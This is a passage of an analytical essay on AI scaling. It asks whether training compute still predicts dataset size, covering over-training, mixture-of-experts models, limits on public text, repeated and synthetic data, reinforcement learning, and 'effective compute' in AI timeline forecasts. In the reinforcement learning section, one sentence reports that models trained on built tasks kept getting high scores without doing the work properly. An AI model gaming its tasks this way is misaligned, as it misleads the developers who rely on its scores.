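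Longer spans smooth out some of this variation. From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1-405B, compute rose about 124-fold and tokens about 53-fold, which gives a k of 0.82, almost the same as the comparison of Epoch AI's current rates. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter helps to explain why the value is so high. The 53-fold increase is the product of three factors:

- The square-root rule accounts for an 11-fold increase, since √124 is about 11.
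- GPT-3 had only 0.3 trillion tokens when the best number for its compute was about 1.0 trillion. Making up that shortfall added a factor of 3.4.
- Llama 3.1-405B had 16 trillion tokens when the best number for its compute was about 11 trillion, which added a factor of 1.4.

Developers could make up GPT-3's shortfall in tokens per parameter only once. A forecaster who extends the 0.82 power assumes that tokens per parameter will keep rising. Between Chinchilla, which already had the recommended ratio, and Llama 3.1-405B, compute rose 66-fold and tokens 11-fold. That gives an exponent k of 0.58, much closer to the square-root rule's 0.5.

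### Why developers train small models on so much text

Several models in the table have far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Developers over-train a model (train it on more text than is compute-optimal) to make it cheaper to run.

Running a model takes only the forward pass, or about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Under the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the best way to split 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute between parameters and tokens is to train a model with 88 billion parameters on 1.6 trillion tokens. A model with 48 billion parameters could reach the same loss, but would need 3.5 trillion tokens and 10²⁴ FLOP.

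The smaller model takes an extra 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train but uses 80 billion fewer FLOP on every token it handles afterwards, so its total compute is lower after about 2 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day. At that rate, a model would pass 2 trillion tokens in about 15 days.

In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) modified the Chinchilla law to include the cost of running the model. They concluded that a developer who expects around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the original law recommends. They also trained 47 models to test their formula and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but laws fitted only to models with ordinary token-to-parameter ratios overestimated how much extra tokens would help at very high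 ratios.

Over-training also has a predictable effect on loss. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They varied the number of tokens per parameter, M, from 5 to 640. Because C = 6ND and M = D/N, compute and M together determine both quantities:

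N = √(C/6M)

D = √(CM/6)

Substituting these into the Chinchilla loss law, and assuming that α and β are equal, gives

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

where η is half of α, and a and b are constants. Changing M changes the term in brackets but leaves the exponent on C the same. If every model in a series has the same M, the reducible loss (the part above E) falls at the same rate as compute grows, whether M is 20 or 640. Gadre and colleagues found this pattern in their runs.

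They then fitted the formula to five small training runs that used 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. The fit accurately predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took over 300 times as much compute. At 640 tokens per parameter, this model was over-trained 32-fold. They also predicted a compute-optimal 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. Developers can therefore estimate in advance what they would lose by over-training, which makes it less risky.

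If M, the number of tokens per parameter, stays constant, the expression for D implies that the number of tokens grows as the square root of compute, even for heavily over-trained models. If M rises, the number of tokens grows faster. Raising M from 20 to 640 at fixed compute multiplies the number of tokens by √32, or about 5.7.

Llama 3-8B, the smallest model of its family, is an extreme example. Training its 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less compute than Megatron-Turing NLG needed in 2021, even though Llama 3-8B was trained on more than 50 times as many tokens.

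Villalobos and colleagues write that developers over-train their largest models less because the wasted compute costs more. They put Llama 3-8B at nearly 100 times the compute-optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters, and Llama 3-70B at 10 times. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, Llama 3.1-405B is at twice the optimal ratio. Compute is therefore a better guide to dataset size for a developer's largest model than for the smaller models released with it.

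### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models weaken the link further, because their compute depends only on the active parameters, which are those used for a given token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. With 22 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, the formula gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Using all 235 billion would give 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten times too much.

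Qwen3-235B-A22B took about an eighth of the compute of Llama 3.1-405B but trained on more than twice as many tokens. Applying the rule of 20 to its compute gives about 4 trillion tokens, a ninth of the true number. Other large open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also trained on many tokens relative to their compute. For DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5, all from Chinese developers, Epoch AI lists 3.0 to 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and datasets of 15 to 23 trillion tokens. The formula implies that each model uses only about 30 to 40 billion parameters per token.

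The number of tokens per parameter also becomes ambiguous. Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's programming model, has about 210 tokens per active parameter but only 16 per total parameter. By the rule of 20, it is heavily over-trained if only active parameters count and slightly under-trained if all of them do. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the rule from dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, so the rule doesn't specify which count to use.

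Among models with known dataset sizes, compute and data were weakly linked from 2024 to 2025. The largest reported dataset grew from 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 to 36 trillion in April 2025, but nearly all the 2025 models on Epoch AI's list used less compute than Llama 3.1-405B. The exception is a preview of Llama 4 Behemoth, which used 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 30 trillion tokens, or 1.4 times the compute and almost twice the data of Llama 3.1-405B.

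### Missing and circular figures

These comparisons leave out most of the largest recent models, because the developers of closed models usually publish neither training compute nor token counts. Epoch AI's table of dataset sizes, which runs to August 2025, has no entry for any version of Claude or Gemini, or for any OpenAI model between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It also lacks Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The fivefold growth in compute therefore applies to a group of models whose data growth is mostly unknown.

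When a developer publishes too little to count operations or chip time, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, based mostly on secondhand reporting, and its 90% interval for such estimates extends 31-fold in either direction. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* separates the figures that developers reported from those that Epoch AI estimated.

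Estimates of the missing token counts are a bigger problem, because they often come from compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra had each trained on about 13 trillion tokens. They calculated this from about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of compute, assuming that the developers had followed the Chinchilla rule, under which dataset size grows with the square root of compute. They used the result only as a rough check and left both models out of their growth estimate. Including them would have made part of the evidence for the square-root rule depend on assuming that rule.

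Their forecast of future dataset sizes relies partly on compute. It gives equal weight to the historical trend of 2.4-fold growth a year and to a projection of √(20C/6) tokens, where C is the expected compute for each year. The two projections agree closely until about 2030, which is some evidence that data has grown roughly as the square root of compute. But the combined forecast isn't independent evidence that compute tracks data, because half of it assumes that relationship.

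Inferring dataset size from compute can also produce implausible numbers. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, four times the next-largest dataset in its table, but only 23 trillion for gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The formula gives the larger figure if gpt-oss-120b used 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and has about 5 billion active parameters. That figure therefore looks like it was inferred from compute, and it is probably not a count of distinct tokens.

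The method used to estimate missing token counts can bias k, the exponent relating dataset size to compute, in either direction. Assuming 20 tokens per parameter pulls k towards 0.5. Dividing compute by six times the parameter count pulls k towards 1, because any error in the compute estimate produces a proportional error in the token count. Whether data grew with compute can be tested only on models with independently reported token counts, and few of the largest models since 2023 meet that condition.

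## When extra compute does not mean extra distinct data

Datasets could grow with compute only as long as developers could find more text. The supply of human writing grows slowly, but developers can use more compute without new text by training a larger model on the same text, training on it several times, or having models generate examples. Compute then still reflects the number of examples processed, but the number of distinct human-made examples may not change.

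### How much public text there is

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues revised their estimate of the stock of public text. They estimated that Google's index contains about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. They used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to estimate that an average page holds 7,000 bytes of plain text, at about 4 bytes per token. Combining these distributions gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with an interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that uncertainty comes from the number of pages.

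Much of this text is of little use for training. Based on filtering experiments, the paper assumes that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making their models much worse. At the median, that leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. The paper then treats repeated training on the same text as equivalent to having three to five times as much text. In their summary for Epoch AI, Villalobos and colleagues put the resulting "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

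The effective stock is the amount of new text that would be as useful as the usable web text read several times, so it is larger than the amount of distinct usable text. The largest reported dataset, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, would already be 18% to 71% of the distinct usable text if all of it came from the public web.

Villalobos and colleagues expect a training run to use the entire effective stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), with a median of 2028. A compute-optimal run on that much data would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Over-training would bring the date forward, to 2027 if developers used five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter.

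Such dates can change a lot. In 2022, the same researchers predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They revised the date after other teams showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections and that models could learn from the same text several times. The first finding raised their estimate of the stock of usable text fivefold, and the second raised it another two- to fivefold.

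The stock of web text grows slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3% a year and the growth of pre-training compute at fourfold a year. At those rates, text would grow by 16% over five years and compute about 1,000-fold. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

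### What larger training runs would need

The table compares the effective stock with the √(20C/6) training tokens that the rule of 20 implies.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens required | Share of 300 trillion | Share if the stock is 1,000 trillion | Share if the stock is 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion | 6% | 2% | 18% |
| 10²⁸ | 183 trillion | 61% | 18% | 183% |
| 10³⁰ | 1,826 trillion | 609% | 183% | 1,826% |

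A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have enough text even at the low end of the interval. At 10²⁸ FLOP, whether there is enough depends on which end is closer to the truth, and at 10³⁰ FLOP there is too little even at the high end. If the largest run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in just under two years and 10³⁰ FLOP in nearly five.

Other sources would help only a little. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Using them would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but would seriously violate users' privacy. Paying people to write more would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

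A developer without enough text can still use more compute by training a larger model on the same text. The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues imply that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP limited to 300 trillion tokens would produce a model as good as one trained with about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP and unlimited text. The shortage would waste more than half the compute, but the model would still be better than any a developer could train with 10²⁹ FLOP.

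This strategy has a limit, because a larger model doesn't reduce the data term in the loss law. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the strategy can provide the equivalent of up to about 100 times more compute-optimal scaling before progress levels off. The Besiroglu constants give a factor of 56. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the runs used to fit the law, to models with very few tokens per parameter, where the law fits less well. Under this strategy, all the growth in compute goes to parameters rather than data, as it did from GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG.

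### What repeated text is worth

Developers can also train a model on the same text more than once. To measure how well this works, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. The models had 10 million to 9 billion parameters and trained on up to 900 billion tokens, for up to 1,500 epochs. In some experiments, they fixed the amount of distinct text and varied the model size and number of epochs. In others, they fixed the compute and varied how much of the text was distinct.

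They then replaced D in the Chinchilla loss law with an effective number of tokens:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. When R is small, D′ is close to the number of tokens processed, U × (1 + R). As R grows, D′ approaches U × (1 + R\*), or about 16 times the distinct text. The table gives values for a model of fixed size, where compute is proportional to the number of epochs.

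| Epochs | Compute relative to one epoch | Equivalent amount of new text, relative to one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.0 |

For up to four epochs, repeated text is almost as good as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion distinct tokens. Gains remain worthwhile until about 16 epochs and fade quickly after that.

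A developer who trains on the same text for four epochs gets nearly the result a forecaster would expect from the compute, with a quarter of the distinct data the forecaster would infer. At 100 epochs, an estimate based on compute overstates the distinct data 100-fold and the effective data about sixfold.

### When repetition makes a model worse

The formula always predicts that another epoch will help at least slightly, but too much repetition can make the model overfit, which raises its loss on new text. Muennighoff and colleagues noted that the formula substantially underestimates the loss in such cases, for example in models trained for 44 epochs.

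*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* adds a penalty to the Chinchilla law to account for this. In its simplest form, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant. Repeated tokens still count towards D in the data term, but each repetition also adds to the loss, especially when the model is large relative to the distinct text. The law fits better than the earlier formula even on data from Muennighoff's own runs.

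With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best model under Muennighoff's law has 950 million parameters and trains for seven epochs, while the best model under the penalty law has 2.2 billion parameters and trains for three. When the researchers trained both, the larger model did better, with a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of 17.7 compared with 19.3. Both models used the same compute and the same text, but the smaller one processed more than twice as many tokens.

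In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared each run on repeated text with a single-epoch run on the same text and a run that used the same compute on entirely new text. They found how much new text would have given the same loss as the repeated run, then divided the gain by the number of repeated tokens. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300.

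In their experiments, a fixed amount of text also limits how much compute is useful. For 500 million distinct tokens, their fitted law predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, using more compute on a larger model or more epochs makes the model worse. The models tested were small, with at most 361 million parameters, and all used the same training recipe.

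### Fixed text and unlimited compute

A better training recipe can push that limit much further. Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorisation, to as much as 30 times the usual strength. With this change, performance kept improving as models grew, up to 140 times the size that the Chinchilla rule recommends for this much text.

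They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They extrapolated to infinitely many infinitely large models and estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. The best group they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. The standard recipe already tuned the number of epochs, so these gains come on top of those from repeating the data.

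Kim's team reports a larger gain, 17.5-fold, when they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one trained on all 73 billion averaged 39.2%. But the full run used the original settings, and reducing the batch size alone raised the score for 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Part of the 17.5-fold gain therefore came from better tuning, which takes no extra compute.

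In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) repeated their data many more times. They trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on 100 million tokens and saved a copy after every two epochs. Each copy learned partly from the predictions of the one before it, and the final system combined the predictions of many copies. They estimated a 12.9-fold gain in data efficiency with 960 epochs in total, though an ordinary group of eight models already gave about a tenfold gain with 256 epochs. These figures use a different baseline from Kim's, so they don't show that q0 is more than twice as effective.

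Extra compute can also make each pass over the text more useful. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on both normal text and copies with random tokens hidden. This helped about as much as 1.3 times the distinct text, but required two forward passes per batch. They found that the benefit of extra text grew with model size, while the Chinchilla law predicts the same benefit at every size.

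In experiments like these, the rule of 20 greatly overestimates the amount of distinct text. The compute figures below use the formula C ≈ 6ND and count every epoch and every model in a group. The figure for Kim's ensemble assumes 16 epochs per model, the number implied by the paper's rule for choosing ensemble settings.

| Experiment | Distinct tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens implied by the rule of 20 | Overestimate |
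|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, best result on the smallest dataset | 100 million | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 9.9 billion | about 100-fold |
| Kim and colleagues, five models | 200 million | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 21 billion | about 100-fold |
| Mandal and colleagues, 960 epochs | 100 million | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 59 billion | about 590-fold |

The researchers deliberately used very little text, so errors for commercial models should be much smaller while developers still have new text to use.

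### Text written by models

A model can also rewrite existing documents or write new ones. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) started with 164,000 web documents totaling 200 million tokens. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article, then trained a 300-million-parameter model on a mix of originals and rewrites.

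With 32 rewrites per document, the loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, about as much as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc" raised the equivalent to 1.64 times, and inserting model-written explanations between parts of the original gave 1.80 times.

The rewrites averaged 708 tokens each and totaled about 3.7 billion tokens, almost 19 times the original text. A count of distinct tokens would include nearly all of them, although they were less useful for training than another 200 million tokens of real text. Generating them took at least 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about nine times as much as training the smaller model on them once. A compute figure for the smaller model that leaves out the rewriting would therefore miss most of the compute used to create its data.

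Llama 3.1 8B had already been trained on trillions of tokens of text, so some of the improvement may come from data outside the 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work with a model trained only on the original data, given enough data and compute, but they did not test this because training such a model was too expensive.

Developers could produce enormous amounts of model-written text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's models, at their reported 2024 rate, would write about 36.5 trillion words a year. They describe the evidence on training with such text as mixed. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can become less varied and less realistic, although mixing in human text helps. The method has worked best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, programming and games.

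### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses such checks to reward a model's attempts at a task. Those attempts are the training examples, much like the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. People still have to provide the tasks and a way to score the attempts.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 programming problems. A model with 100 billion parameters makes 1,000 attempts at each, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. That comes to 100 billion tokens. Generating the tokens takes two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, and training on them takes another six, for a total of 8 × 10²² FLOP. If the developer doubles the number of attempts, compute and examples processed both double, but the number of problems stays at 10,000.

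If the developer trains on only some of the attempts, compute grows even faster than the number of training examples. Estimates of compute from chip time are also less reliable for reinforcement learning. In its estimates of developers' spending, Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of their peak speed during reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% during pre-training, because generating text uses chips less efficiently. Assuming 30% for a reinforcement learning run that achieved 10% would overestimate its compute threefold.

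There are few figures on how much compute developers use this way. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pre-training the base model. It also reports that Cursor used 20 times as much reinforcement learning as before, on the same base model. If both figures are right, total training compute rose at least 1.9-fold with no new pre-training text. The post claims that this is now true of leading developers in general, but one company's figures are not enough to show that.

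Other accounts describe the shift to reinforcement learning without giving a share. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from scaling up pre-training a million-fold, and developers then turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel (2026), at the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe AI developers as focused on scaling reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI has cautioned that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

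Reinforcement learning has only a moderate effect on estimates of pre-training text until it uses most of the compute. Suppose a developer follows the rule of 20 for pre-training, then spends an equal amount of compute on reinforcement learning. Applying the rule to the total would overestimate the amount of text by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. If reinforcement learning used 90% of the total, the factor would be about 3.2. Forecasters could not tell from the total in either case how many tasks people had built.

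Those tasks could become the scarce data. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and companies that build training tasks. Mathematics and coding tasks came first, and demand is now growing for tasks based on office work, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets. The interviewees found it hard to maintain quality as they hired more people to write tasks, and models kept getting high scores without doing the work properly.

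### A worse measure of data, or a better measure overall

This evidence may mean that compute is becoming a worse measure of dataset size. The experiments with fixed text support this most directly, because developers could raise compute by several orders of magnitude without adding any distinct tokens. Generated text and reinforcement learning weaken the link further, because forecasters can't tell from compute how much of the data people supplied. To know whether developers are collecting more human-made data, forecasters will have to count it separately.

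The other reading is that developers can increasingly use compute in place of data. If so, a forecaster who cares about capabilities may not need to track data at all, because the compute total would include whatever was needed to overcome a shortage. The best evidence is that repeating data for the first few epochs barely reduces performance compared with using new data. Kim and colleagues also found at least a fivefold gain for their full method at every dataset size they tested, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and models with lower loss tended to score better on other tests.

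Compute can work as a single measure in this way, though, only if a given amount of it replaces a predictable amount of data. The experiments suggest that the amount varies widely. A second epoch is almost as good as new text, but under Muennighoff's formula a hundredth epoch adds almost nothing. Chai and Xiong found that the order of training also matters. Repeating one block of text several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the same repetitions across the whole run.

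The gains are also small compared with projected growth in compute. Under the rule of 20, data requirements grow as the square root of compute, so a fivefold gain in data efficiency covers a 25-fold rise in compute, or two years of growth at fivefold a year. The effective stock already includes some of this gain, because it counts usable text three to five times to allow for repetition. Tests of the more elaborate methods for pre-training from scratch used at most a few billion tokens, about one hundred-thousandth of that stock, so it is uncertain whether their gains would hold at the scale developers would need.

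Compute is a more convincing substitute for data in fields where a program can check the answers, because developers can keep generating new examples for as long as models can learn from the tasks. For other kinds of knowledge, the experiments support substituting compute for text only up to a few times the amount available. Compute is likely to outgrow text by a far larger factor over the next decade if current trends continue.

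## How later forecasts put data inside "effective compute"

Later forecasts in the style of the biological anchors report express improvements in training as additional compute. They multiply physical training compute by the gain in efficiency since a reference year, and call the result effective compute. If new methods reach the same result with a third of the operations needed in the reference year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP.

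The efficiency gain is usually called algorithmic progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho writes that the term is probably a misnomer. Better data can also reduce the compute needed for a given result, and the measurement doesn't distinguish its effect from that of better algorithms.

### How better data turns into algorithmic progress

Suppose a developer has a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens as GPT-3 was. Its loss is about 2.009 under the loss law with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants. The developer then makes two changes but keeps the same network design and training algorithm.

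| Version | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 2.009 | 1 |
| Best split between parameters and tokens | 41 billion | 780 billion | 1.9 × 10²³ | 2.009 | 1.6-fold |
| Best split, and text worth twice as much per token | 41 billion | 390 billion | 9.6 × 10²² | 2.009 | 3.3-fold |

The first change is to train a smaller model on 2.6 times as much text, which reaches the same loss with 61% of the compute. The second is to filter the text so that the model learns as much from each token as it did from two before. The developer then needs half as many tokens for the same model, which halves compute. In general, if each token replaces q of the old ones, the efficiency gain is q.

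An analyst who knew only the compute and the loss would record a 3.3-fold improvement in algorithms. The analyst could not identify the cause from the token count either, because the count rose by only 30% from the first row to the last.

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) supports treating quality this way. Its experiments varied the share of uncorrupted data from 50% to 100%, and this changed only the data term in the loss law. Moderate corruption did less harm than losing the same share of the data would have, so cleaning the data may also bring a less than proportional gain.

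Real comparisons have the same problem. Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released five years later. The two used about the same training compute, but the newer model scores much higher on MMLU, and from this he derives an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year. By Epoch AI's count, gpt-oss-20b trained on 23 trillion tokens, about 77 times as many as GPT-3, though Epoch may have inferred that count from compute. Physical compute doesn't reflect this growth in data, so the comparison counts the whole improvement as efficiency.

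### Measuring the efficiency gain

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown used a method that mostly avoids this problem. According to Cotra's summary, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes, they reimplemented six leading image networks from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. The 2019 network needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, and the compute needed halved roughly every 16 months. Because the task was fixed, a newer, better dataset could not explain the gain. The newer networks' developers had found ways to use fewer operations per picture, or fewer passes over the pictures.

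Language models are harder to compare in this way because developers change the text as well as the network. Most researchers therefore work from published results. They either fit a line through the compute of models that reached similar scores in different years, or fit a statistical model to compute, performance and release date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used the second method on over 200 models. It estimated a threefold gain a year, and about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

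*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead combines scores from many tests. It leaves out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, because the compute for their final training run doesn't include the compute used to train and run the larger model. Ho puts DistilBERT's training compute at 3% of the original BERT's, with 97% of the capabilities. Counting only the final run would therefore make distillation look like a roughly 30-fold algorithmic gain.

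The highest estimate in the table below comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The post measures how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. The table also includes Ho's own guess and an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker from his list.

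| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025, including post-training | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (80%, around an overall guess of 20) |
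| Ho's own guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The central estimates range from 3 to 60 partly because they measure different things. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the MIRI post objected that its result depends largely on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. In the commenter's view, the developers of both models used a great deal of compute to make up for poor efficiency, so later models could easily match them with much less. That makes the figure more relevant to how quickly followers catch up than to progress at the frontier.

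*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three other estimates that are closer together. Epoch AI, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and another team all put the total at roughly three- or fourfold a year, but their agreement doesn't help to identify where the total comes from.

Ho's papers assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that developers with the most compute may also have better algorithms and data, which could bias the estimates in either direction. Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as little as one-ninth of the rate one of his papers estimated.

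### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach of 2023 includes data explicitly, through the loss law. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) set out to estimate an upper bound on the compute needed for a model whose writing an expert couldn't tell from a person's. They assume such a model would be at least as competent as the people it imitates.

Barnett and Besiroglu start from the amount by which a model's loss exceeds the irreducible minimum, E. In information theory, this excess measures how different the model's text is from real text. The smaller it is, the more text a judge must read to tell them apart. To be 90% confident, an ideal judge needs a number of tokens roughly equal to 1.8 divided by the excess loss. Human judges miss much of the evidence, so they multiply this number by a "slowdown factor". Barnett and Besiroglu then use C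 = 6ND to find the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) that reaches the required loss with the least compute (C).

Epoch AI turned this into an interactive forecast. The forecast assumed that a transformative model should be able to write between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens before an expert could tell that a model wrote them, a range based on the length of a scientific paper. The median slowdown factor was 53. At the middle of the range, about 21,000 tokens, the excess loss would have to be about 0.0044.

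The table works out what this loss implies under two sets of constants.

| Constants | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Multiple of 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.1 × 10³⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ | about 16,000 |
| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024 | 2.9 × 10³² | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | about 77 |

The last column compares the requirement with the effective stock of public text. Even under the refitted constants, the model would need far more text than exists. The forecast therefore includes data as a requirement, but its other inputs are spending, hardware and algorithmic progress, none of which limits the supply of text.

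The requirement in effective FLOP also can't be converted back into tokens for a future model. If methods become 1,000 times as efficient, a developer might need a thousandth of the tokens, or the same number of tokens with a thousandth of the operations on each. Epoch AI took its assumed rate of efficiency growth from computer vision and adjusted it for the change of field. It started from about 2.5-fold a year, the estimate in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), which analysed over a hundred ImageNet models. The rate doesn't show how much text a future language model would save.

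Because the Direct Approach gives an upper bound, Epoch AI further adjusted the compute requirements, moving them closer to 10²⁵ FLOP. With its default settings, the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029. Epoch AI described this result as an illustration of what extrapolation predicts, not as its overall view. Barnett and Besiroglu also cautioned that the 2022 law strictly applies only to the model and dataset behind it, and that dataset was internet text rather than scientific work.

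### Models of AI takeoff

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, published by Open Philanthropy, forecasts how quickly AI would go from automating some work to automating nearly all of it. Davidson defines effective compute as software multiplied by physical compute. In his example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. He simulates research on software, research on hardware, and spending on training runs. Neither the definition nor this list includes data separately, so any benefit from better data would have to appear as better software.

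The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also uses effective compute in its forecasts. Its current model extrapolates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. In the model, effective compute increases 10,000-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That figure combines larger training runs with every other improvement, so readers can't tell how much of the increase came from data.

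### Why the biological anchors dates were late

In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's later figures. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) discusses the results and applies most of them to Cotra's report too. The forecasts had effective compute growing about 3.6-fold a year, but by Epoch AI's figures it grew 10.7-fold a year.

The larger number combines 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute with a threefold annual gain in efficiency. The original assumptions were about 2.8-fold and 1.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the faster efficiency gain accounts for about three quarters of the difference. Over five years, the two forecasts of effective compute would differ by a factor of about 230, and the difference in efficiency alone would produce a factor of 65.

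Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet result, which corresponds to an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered that rate because progress might be slower on a transformative task than on a simple benchmark that researchers could optimise directly. Alexander explains the error by arguing that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019, with little room left for improvement, while frontier AI had plenty.

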